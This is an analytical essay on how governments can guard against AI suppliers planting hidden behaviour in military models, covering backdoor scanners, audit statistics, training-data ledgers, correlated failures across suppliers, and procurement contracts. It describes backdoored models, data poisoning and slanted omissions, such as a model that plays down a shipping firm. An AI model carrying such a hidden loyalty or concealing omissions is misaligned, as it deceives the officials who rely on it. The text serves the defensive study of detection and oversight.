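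Other white-box tools search for a backdoor's trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a Microsoft scanner, which caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none. When the planted behaviour was insecure code, which takes many forms, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. None of the tested models had more than 14 billion parameters.

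*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that examines the weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but the models had fewer than 400 million parameters, and its overall ranking failed on eight models trained to resist it. The tool in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds phrases that resemble the trigger without setting off the behaviour. Investigators would still learn which subject to examine, even without the exact words. The white-box method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* worked on all seven models that clearly showed their planted behaviour.

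These results are encouraging for simple backdoors in small models. It is much less clear what an auditor should look for in a model that serves someone's interests without a fixed trigger or action.

AuditBench also gives reason to doubt that access to the weights helps by itself. Its black-box tools did best overall, partly because the agent struggled to identify the hidden behaviour from noisy internal readings. One technique, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the agent's success from 35.5% to 22.3% because models falsely reported faults. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the readings.

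Anthropic already uses monitors based on its interpretability research, the study of how models work internally. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also explained that the company needs them because reading a model's answers and written reasoning may reveal less over time, as newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Black-box methods could therefore become less useful before white-box methods are ready to replace them.

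### Training data and the records of training

People and software can search training data for examples that would teach a model to misbehave, but there is an enormous amount of it. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If a filter catches 99.9% of harmful text, an attacker would need about 287 million harmful tokens, or 0.0003% of the total, for enough to get through. The exact figure is doubtful because the calculation relies on a finding from far smaller models that 250 documents are enough to teach a model to misbehave.

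Auditors looking for behaviour that the developer itself planted can narrow their search. If Davidson is right that the people who run fine-tuning are best placed to give a model secret goals, auditors should start with the fine-tuning data, and there is far less of it than pretraining data. Banerjee and Aarne think it is easier to find the data behind a known behaviour than to look for anything suspicious. For instance, if analysts notice that a model plays down one shipping firm, auditors can search for training examples that involve shipping. But Banerjee and Aarne know of no way to detect some recent kinds of disguised data.

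An auditor also needs to know that the data is complete, since a hostile developer could leave out the incriminating part. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that would make this harder. Before training, the developer computes a hash from the full list of documents. During training, it regularly records which documents it has just used and a hash of the updated weights. Each entry includes the previous entry's hash, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking every later link. The final hash of the weights should match the file the state receives.

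The ledger shows that nobody has altered the records, but not that they were accurate when the developer made them. An auditor could check this by repeating part of the training and comparing the results. This is difficult at present because two runs with the same data and settings can produce slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training that auditors can reproduce exactly.

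Storage is another obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so keeping a copy after each of 100,000 training steps would require 200,000 terabytes. The hashes of all those copies would fit in a few megabytes, but an auditor can do little with a hash if nobody kept the copy it was computed from.

Developers treat their data as a trade secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes that the developer supply a cryptographic proof that fine-tuning used the declared data, without revealing the data. The state would still need someone it trusts to read the data, because the proof would not show whether the data was harmless.

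### Watching the model at work

The place name or date that triggers a backdoor may not appear until the model is in use. Monitoring means recording what the model reads, writes and does, and having people or a different model review the record. If an agent that books fuel opens a general's personnel file, someone should find out why. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend giving the model narrow tasks and running it on isolated computers, which limits the damage it can do before anyone notices. In a static deployment, the state has to do the monitoring itself.

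Logs are less useful for detecting omissions, unless they also list the reports the model left out and someone reads those reports. They become valuable once someone suspects hidden behaviour, because investigators with the old prompts and the old copy of the model can repeat the work and examine the model's internal activity with newer tools.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose that one in every 100 models offered to governments has some hidden behaviour. An audit catches half of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. If auditors test 10,000 models, 100 have hidden behaviour, and the audit flags 50 of them and passes 50. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models and passes the other 9,405. Among the models that pass, the share with hidden behaviour is

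50 ÷ (50 + 9,405) ≈ 0.5%

and among the models that the audit flags, it is

50 ÷ (50 + 495) ≈ 9%

A pass therefore only halves an already small risk, and about ten out of eleven alarms are false. The 9% chance that an alarm is correct would not justify prosecuting a developer, but it is nine times the original risk, so a ministry could reasonably keep the model out of targeting until auditors had examined the weights and the data.

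All these figures are assumptions, and nobody knows the real ones. If one model in ten had hidden behaviour, the risk would be about 5.5% after a pass and 53% after an alarm. If the audit caught only 22% of cases, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, a pass would lower a 1% risk to 0.8%.

A second audit helps if it can catch cases the first one misses. With the same error rates and fully independent mistakes, two passes would reduce the 1% risk to about 0.3%. Asking the same questions again would achieve almost nothing, which is a reason to combine methods that need different kinds of access, such as paired questions and an inspection of the fine-tuning data.

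The calculation also assumes that the developer doesn't know the test. A hostile developer that could run the audit in advance would deliver only a model that passed, and the state would learn very little from the result. Evaluators therefore need to keep some of their questions secret and change them from time to time.

### Who can do the testing

The US Department of Defense and cloud providers test each new version of Claude, which is a good way to notice if the model has become worse. Nothing in Judge Lin's account of these tests suggests that the evaluators examined the weights for hidden behaviour or saw the training data.

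The department also has a more independent test office, under its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 to find out whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and the director sends Congress an annual report, which has a public version. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. By law the director can see any department records the job requires, but these would include a developer's training data only if the developer had handed it over. Even before the cut, the office had far more experience with aircraft and missiles than with language models.

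The Commerce Department has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement of those agreements did not mention training data. The centre can publish its findings, and in 2025 it released a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The centre belongs to the same executive branch that buys models for the armed forces, which is one argument for the proposal to create an evaluator that answers to Congress.

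Banerjee and Aarne want the government to organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. If separate auditors then had to find the planted behaviour, the exercises could show how often an audit catches it in a full-sized model. The calculation above uses an assumed rate.

Some private evaluators now have much deeper access than the published arrangements give government testers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove confidential details. Its other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower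 rights to publish.

A developer's right to redact an outside assessment can limit what readers are able to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. An army that relied on the public version would have to trust METR's judgement, because it could not check the main evidence.

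OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying models during training, testing and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

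Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise.

There is a good case for putting evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Someone looking for a planted loyalty would also want to examine the training data and records and talk to the people who worked on them. An engineer who found strange examples in the data could show them to an evaluator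 whom the chief executive cannot fire, an option that the engineer Crypto AG dismissed in 1977 did not have.

These evaluators still need the company's invitation, and they mostly aren't looking for attempts by executives to make a model favour them. The questions Apollo has announced are about models that undermine human control on their own initiative. The evaluators' findings may also not apply to the model an army uses. A matching hash can confirm that the army received the same file the evaluators examined. If the developer trained a separate version for classified work, someone with a security clearance would have to repeat the audit on it.

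## Several suppliers, state-held models and working without AI

No audit can prove that a model is free of hidden harmful behavior, so a state also has reason to depend less on any one developer. A developer's leverage depends on four conditions: the model does important work, the developer has some influence over it, nobody notices the effect of that influence in time, and the state has no substitute. Using several suppliers, holding its own models and being able to work without AI each weaken only one or two of these conditions.

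| Form of independence | Condition it weakens | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models doing the same task | Nobody notices; no substitute | Computing power, and time to look into disagreements | Failures that the models share |
| Tasks divided among suppliers | The work matters, since each supplier does less of it | More contracts and more testing | Each supplier is indispensable somewhere |
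| Fixed copy held by the state | Influence during use | An ageing model | Planted behaviour, and the need for the next version |
| Open-weight model | Influence during use; no substitute | Usually some loss of ability | Behaviour planted before release |
| Model built by the state | The company's influence | Money, scarce staff and ability | Insiders, and whoever directs the project |
| Practised work without AI | No substitute; nobody notices, if staff check the same material | Staff time | Jobs too fast or too large for people |

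### Comparing models or dividing the work

A ministry with three suppliers can gain redundancy by giving all three models the same task and comparing the results. It can instead divide the work, giving intelligence summaries to one supplier, logistics to another and software to a third. Officials may describe either arrangement as having several suppliers, but a ministry that divides the work has no backup supplier for any task.

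Assume that each model has a 5% chance of failing at an important moment, either because its developer has cut it off or because its answer is badly wrong. If all three do the same task, their failures are independent, and two failures defeat the task, the risk is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If the ministry divides the work and an operation needs all three parts, the risk that at least one part fails is

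1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If a single supplier did all the work, the risk of failure would be 5%. Dividing the work among several suppliers makes at least one failure more likely but a total failure much less likely.

Dividing work among several suppliers is more useful against a coup. A behaviour planted in one model can delay only the units that use that model, so a plotter who wants to delay 15 battalions at once will have trouble if they are split evenly among three suppliers. This fits the recommendation of Davidson and colleagues that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Division works only if units with the same job use different models. If one supplier handles fuel for the whole army, that supplier can still stop all 15 battalions.

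The 0.7% figure also depends on the models failing independently. Suppose a fifth of each model's failure risk comes from something that disables all three together, a common-cause failure. The shared cause then has a probability of 1%, and the chance that at least two models fail for separate reasons is about 0.48%. The total risk is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0048 ≈ 1.5%

This is twice the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for two-thirds of it. Buying more models hardly helps, and no number of suppliers could bring the risk below 1%. With five models, if three had to fail to defeat the task, the risk would be about 0.1% if failures were independent and 1.1% with the shared cause.

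### How often separate versions fail together

Engineers have known for decades that separately written programs do not fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not consult one another. The individual programs were very reliable. In a million tests, six never failed and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

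Yet on 1,255 of those tests, at least two versions failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the instructions, which an earlier experiment had already tested.

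*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent. Redundancy still helped, because single programs failed 387 times on average in a million tests, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times on average, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. But if failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once.

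Language models share mistakes on ordinary questions too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A ministry that buys only the best models is therefore likely to get models that make similar mistakes.

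This appears to be true of recent models. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, versions of GPT, Claude and Grok from 2026 had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. They were right about 92% of the time, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always fail together. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation. Here it gives

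3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

In the example with a 5% failure rate, a correlation of 0.56 would raise the risk of two failures from 0.7% to about 3%. Three suppliers would then be only slightly better than one.

A majority vote among models can do worse than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. A buyer who tests models two at a time may therefore underestimate the chance that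 all of them fail at once.

### Why a planted slant is easier to catch

These experiments measured unintended errors, which models share because they were trained on similar material or because a question is hard. Other models are less likely to share a slant that one developer has planted, since rival developers have no reason to plant the same one.

In the earlier example, a ministry's model condenses 1,000 reports and omits 10% of the ordinary ones by mistake, but 60% of the ten that name a certain shipping firm. Suppose a rival's model reads the same reports and omits 10% of both kinds. On average, about 95 reports will be missing from the slanted digest but present in the rival's. That is few enough for an analyst to read, unlike the full 1,000, and about five of them will name the firm. If the two models shared more of their accidental omissions, the list would be shorter and the firm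 would stand out more clearly, although shared errors make a vote among models less reliable.

The ministry should compare the reports the two models used and the names they listed, because their summaries will never be worded the same. It also needs a rule for what to do when the models disagree. Knight and Leveson described the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran side by side. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the pilots could land without it. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

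Trains can wait at a red signal, and an intelligence office can usually have a person review a disputed report. A headquarters under missile attack may be unable to pause safely, so its commanders need to decide beforehand whose answer they will use.

### What the Pentagon's suppliers have in common

The US Department of Defense has been replacing Claude on its classified networks with models from several developers. In September 2026 Michael told Vincent that all the work on the Maven Smart System had moved off Claude months earlier. He wanted several models mainly because the leading developer changes often, and a department tied to one developer might fall behind. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, so each had advantages "depending on the mission".

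Having several suppliers makes it harder for one developer to coerce the department, but it protects much less against deception. Choosing a model to suit the mission divides the work among models, and nothing in Michael's account suggests that two models routinely do the same job so that someone can compare the results. GenAI.mil offers three models, but officers get a second opinion only if they think to ask for one. Running three models on a task also takes roughly three times as much computing power as running one, and the department was already short of capacity. It could reserve comparison for target lists and major assessments.

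The suppliers also share several things that could fail together.

The *integrator* is the most obvious dependency that the models share. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Changing the language model inside Maven would not make the department any less dependent on Palantir. A fault in the platform, or a bad instruction from Palantir to every model on it, would affect them all.

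Models from different developers may also depend on the same *cloud*. If they run in one company's data centres, one outage or one decision by the host could remove both the main model and its spare. Toh and Mullins also link to a report that a custom Navy cloud could not move off Microsoft's Azure without being rebuilt.

*Training data* overlaps because developers collect much of the same public text. If an outsider poisons a popular public source, several developers may collect the poisoned text. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share, including data, ancestry and the software around them, and argues that buying from different companies deals with only one of the six and part of another.

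*Distillation*, training one model on the output of another, can pass on traits that the training text never mentions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small "teacher" models a preference for an animal, then trained "student" models on lists of numbers the teachers had produced. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of the students picked up more of the preference than any student in the comparison group. That fell to 19%, and the effect was usually slight, when the two shared neither starting weights nor the order of their training data. A small model's preference for bears is very different from a secret loyalty, but a ministry still should not count a model distilled from its main one as an independent backup.

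Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of systems. For example, if one model checks another's code, it might miss 10% of the flaws planted by testers but 30% of those the other model introduced. The ratio of the miss rates is then three, which makes the checker a poor choice for reviewing that model's code. A ratio near one suggests independence. A ministry could use this test to choose its second supplier instead of assuming that models from different companies are independent, though it would have to repeat the test with each new version.

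### The price of a fixed copy

A state that keeps a static deployment gives up newer models, which in 2026 were improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

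If that pace continues, the newest models after *t* months will handle tasks longer than the fixed copy can by a factor of

2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

The newest models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a three-month-old copy can, 3.2 times as long as a six-month-old copy and 10 times as long as a year-old one. Suppose a ministry installs a new copy every six months and tests each one for two months first. The copy in use will always be between two and eight months old, and the newest models will handle tasks 1.5 to 4.7 times as long. Cutting the tests from two months to two weeks would shrink those factors by only about a quarter, a small gain for a much weaker inspection. Installing new copies more often would narrow the gap more.

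METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and being able to complete tasks ten times as long does not make a model ten times as useful to an army. A fixed copy of a model translates intercepted messages as well in its second year as in its first, provided the language and subject have not changed much. Its age matters most where an opponent has newer AI, especially in network defence. A state could therefore keep one copy for years for translation and routine summaries, but replace the copy it uses for cyber defence more often, which would require more testing staff.

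Old versions of a model are worth keeping after they are replaced, so that analysts can compare them with new ones. If a new version leaves out a company that the old one regularly identified in the same files, analysts have a reason to investigate. The comparison won't reveal a bias that the developer planted in both versions.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model gives a state a substitute that no developer can withdraw, because thousands of people have already downloaded it. The state can also retrain it without permission. Outside researchers can examine the same weights, as CrowdStrike and Hirundo did with Chinese coding models, so many more people can check the model for planted behaviour than can check a classified version that only one customer holds.

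Those two investigations also show the weakness of this remedy. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some of them wrote less secure code for customers whom the Chinese government dislikes. Developers who publish weights often keep the training data private, so an auditor still lacks the most useful evidence. Open-weight models also tend to trail the best closed ones. At the rate of progress METR reports, a six-month lag would mean they could handle tasks only about a third as long.

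A weaker model can still be a good check on a stronger one. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together, because the small models were individually right only about two-thirds of the time. They would raise many false alarms in an intelligence office, so it makes more sense to use such a model to flag disagreements than to give it an equal vote.

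### Models that a state builds itself

A state that trains its own model need not fear a private developer. But insiders can still alter the model, and whoever directs the project gains great power. Critics more often complain that the model will not be good enough.

France has chosen a domestic company over a government laboratory. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris developer, to use the company's models on infrastructure that France controls. This protects France if Washington decides to cut off an American service. Mistral's leaders and engineers could still in principle plant a behaviour in the models as easily as any other developer's could, but French police and courts have jurisdiction over them. France is also not self-sufficient, since a partnership between Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise won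 the contract to build the ministry's classified supercomputer for AI.

South Korea has put more weight on building models from scratch. In 2025 its government chose five teams to compete for public support in developing a national model, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped two of them. One was Naver Cloud, which the government judged had failed its test of independence by using a component of Alibaba's Qwen. The programme is mainly civilian, but an army would want the same check, because a model described as national may still contain foreign parts.

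The case against states building their own models is that soldiers would have to rely on worse ones. Michael objected to depending on one developer because American forces might be left with a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier", and a government laboratory could fall behind just as easily. Few states can match the leading companies' computing power or hire their researchers. GenAI.mil, which runs commercial models, has drawn far more users than the military laboratories' own models did before it. That is weak evidence about quality, because the department promoted the portal heavily, but it gives little reason to think the laboratories could have met the demand.

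Toh and Mullins accept that independence is expensive and think the government should pay for it. They trace the problem to the late 1970s, when Washington began to give up its own capacity to develop weapons and technology, hoping that competition would lower costs. Defence firms then merged, and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and oversee key parts of its AI systems, particularly the data that models process into intelligence, but they do not propose a complete break with commercial suppliers.

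This is a more convincing programme than building a national rival to the frontier models. A ministry that owns its data and the software connecting it to a model can change models much faster. It also does not need to use its own model every day. A model that can do three-quarters of the commercial model's work would be a good reserve, though a poor replacement. In a cut-off, the ministry would lose a quarter of that work, instead of the half it would lose with a fallback that covers only half.

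### Drills without AI

People are the only substitute that shares no weights, cloud or integrator with the model, but they lose skills they do not use. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. Some evidence suggests that relying on AI also weakens skills. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics began using it and in 22.4% afterwards, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed too, but the AI had been in use for only a few months.

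In a drill, a headquarters or police control room turns off its AI models without warning for a day and carries on with maps, telephones, keyword searches and written lists. Officers record which jobs they finished, how long each took and which they could not do. This measures how much of the models' work the staff can cover, which most offices would otherwise have to guess.

Regular drills without the model would reduce a unit's output only slightly. If the unit produces 85% of its normal output without the model, one drill day in every 20 would lose it 0.75% of a year's work, or less than two working days. This figure leaves out the larger expense of keeping enough trained people, whom a department may no longer have if it has filled vacancies with software.

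Drills can also expose deception if staff work on material that the model has already processed. Two analysts who search the original files for a day may find the shipping firm that the digest left out. They will make mistakes, and may make some of the same ones, as Knight and Leveson's students did, but they are unlikely to share a bias that a developer planted in the model.

Some work is now done too fast for staff to manage without AI. No staff could prepare target lists by hand for long at the pace of the first day of the war with Iran. A commander whose plan requires that pace needs either a second tested model ready or a slower plan that the staff have practised.

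## Contract rules, and the danger of sole control by the executive

A government gets a fixed copy of a model, an audit or a backup supplier only if a contract or law requires someone to provide it. The United States rewrote many of its rules for buying AI in 2026. Most of the new rules cover what officials may do with a model, and few cover how the model behaves.

### What the rules require

In a January strategy memo, Hegseth told Department of War staff to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave them 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, with no further limits set by the developer.

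Under the memo, the department must also choose suppliers partly by how soon they can deliver new models and how objective those models' answers are. The department's AI office had 90 days to work out how to measure objectivity. Suppliers must document their systems' open interfaces well enough for another company to use them without the main contractor's help, a requirement meant to reduce lock-in. These are all instructions to staff, so a later secretary could cancel them with another memo.

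Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that Google's May agreement to put AI on classified networks is "for lawful operational use". By September the government had not released the agreement's text, which would show what limits, if any, Google had kept.

Civilian agencies follow different rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to guard against dependence on one vendor, for example by making sure they could move their data and models elsewhere. That memo exempts national security systems, where dependence matters most for the use of force. A July 2025 presidential order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles".

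The most detailed contract terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government. In March 2026 GSA proposed an irrevocable licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and a ban on refusals based on a supplier's own policies. It dropped both in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

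The final clause took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that stays in force until the agency withdraws it or finishes formal rulemaking, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explained. Contracting officers may add it to older contracts but do not have to. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that it overrides any conflicting terms of service. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes its main protections for the buyer:

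- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one.
- Within seven days of identifying a change that makes a model less truthful, less capable or less well guarded, the contractor must describe the change, its purpose and the harm found.
- The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it.
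- For agents, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps and sources, as far as the system keeps such records.

Will adds that the government can suspend a model at any time. A federal police agency that buys a chatbot through GSA would get all these rights, but the clause does not cover the Department of Defense's own agreements with developers.

The protections are weaker when an agency buys through an integrator. If another company decides when to retire the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. The seven-day rule also depends on the contractor admitting that something has changed, which a developer that weakened a model on purpose would be very unlikely to do.

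Congress has been less specific. Both committee versions of the defence authorization act for 2026 told the department to set up teams to assess and oversee its models, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The act, which became law in December 2025, requires such a team and security standards for the AI the department buys, covering risks such as insider threats and poisoned data. While the bill was before Congress, Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that it would also cut back the testing that shows whether products do what contractors promise.

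In early December 2026, Congress was still weighing what to put in the act for 2027, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). The Senate committee's provisions on human judgement and safety reporting were therefore still proposals.

A separate Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, comes closest to addressing the danger from a developer's own insiders. It would apply to companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more. They would have to report who has access to their weights and training, and any sabotage or suspicious behaviour by their models, and certify every 90 days that this information is still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report an incident such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw.

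These reports would help against an engineer acting alone, because the employer would also want to catch that engineer. They would help less against a chief executive, who could decide what the company reports. But someone would have to sign a false certification, and that person would risk prosecution.

### The right to use a model and how it behaves

Suppose a contract allows any lawful use, and an officer asks the model to plan a raid. The model refuses because of how its developer trained it. The government can complain under the contract, but the officer still has no plan. If the model instead leaves a company out of an intelligence summary, nobody has broken the "lawful use" term, because the analyst was free to ask anything. A right of use therefore addresses open refusal, which is one kind of withholding, but not deception or redirection.

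Hegseth's objectivity criterion does concern behaviour, but it targets ideology. The memo rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. A benchmark of political questions would not catch a model that protected a single shipping firm. GSA's June draft had a similar aim, though it usefully listed where a slant can enter, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, standing instructions and the documents a model searches. The final clause lets the government test for "other factors" of its choosing, so an agency could check for favouritism towards the developer.

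In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, argues that contracts are a poor way to govern military AI. She points out that a contract binds only those who signed it, and that the parties can change it in private. Much of the reporting suggests that the department's AI deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. Those rules supply standard clauses and a procedure for disputes, so without them each side has only the protections it negotiated.

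After protests by the public and employees, OpenAI announced on March 2 that under its agreement, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman asks what happens if analysts use a model to study foreign messages and it incidentally produces a file on an American. If the word "intentionally" excuses this, the limit may mean little. The agreement also refers to existing law, and the government is usually the only party interpreting that law when the system is used. A contractor that disagrees may get a ruling months or years later, and the remedy is normally money.

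The delay also affects the government. If a developer misleads it, the government can cancel the contract, but only after the damage is done. Under the GSA clause, a contractor dismissed for cause pays at most 25% of the affected order's value in decommissioning costs. For a $20 million order, that cap is $5 million, which might not cover the cost of rebuilding the software around a different model.

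Tillipman also notes that OpenAI's contract allows every lawful use, yet the company keeps filters that could block a lawful request, and its published terms do not resolve this conflict. Hegseth's memo suggests that the department would expect OpenAI to let such a request through. OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* is more hopeful about procurement. It argues that governments can turn legal and political aims into concrete technical requirements, and so influence a system's design before anyone deploys it. This is compatible with most of Tillipman's argument. Although a contract is a bad way to decide whom the state may watch, it is a good way to obtain a file, a log or a month of testing, because an official can check whether the supplier has delivered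 it.

### Requirements that would do more

Many federal AI purchases give the government little more than an ordinary customer would get. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that the government most often buys AI as commercial software, on commercial terms. A state that wants protection against its supplier has to ask for more, and each added requirement has drawbacks.

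| Requirement | Harm it blocks | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Surprise replacements and weakened service | Changes the developer hides, and behaviour planted from the start | Staff to test each change |
| Transfer of weights | A sudden cut-off, and changes during use | Planted behaviour, and the need for the next version | Computers, and protection against theft |
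| Training records | Planted behaviour that leaves a trace in the data | Harmful training that nobody recognises | Storage, and the developer's trade secrets |
| Audit access | Slants and backdoors that testers can find | Behaviour whose trigger nobody tries | Cleared experts, and delay |
| Standby supplier | A long loss of service | Failures the two suppliers share | Capacity that mostly stands idle |
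| Exit test | Dependence that officials underestimate | Planted behaviour in either model | Staff time and some disruption |
| Limits on developer staff | Changes made on site, and leaks about operations | Anything done before delivery | Slower repairs |

Some of these requirements depend on others. Audit access is much less useful if the developer can replace the model the next day, so the state should also get either the weights or a promise of notice of any change, which it can verify by checking the model file's hash. GSA's June draft called for at least 30 days' notice before a planned change. A headquarters needs advance notice because a report sent a week after a change may arrive after the operation.

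The notice period also has to fit Hegseth's 30-day deadline for putting new models into service. If the department ran the 30 days of parallel testing that GSA asks for, the tests would have to start on the day of release, and there would be no time left to act on the results.

In an exit test, a unit moves a real task to its standby supplier and records how long the switch takes and how much work it loses. A contract could hold back part of the payment until the test succeeds. If a promised two-week move takes six months, officials learn this before any dispute with the developer begins.

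When a contract ends, the GSA clause requires the contractor to delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This stops a former supplier from keeping a model trained on government files, but an agency that forgot to ask for a copy could lose a model it had spent a year adapting to its work.

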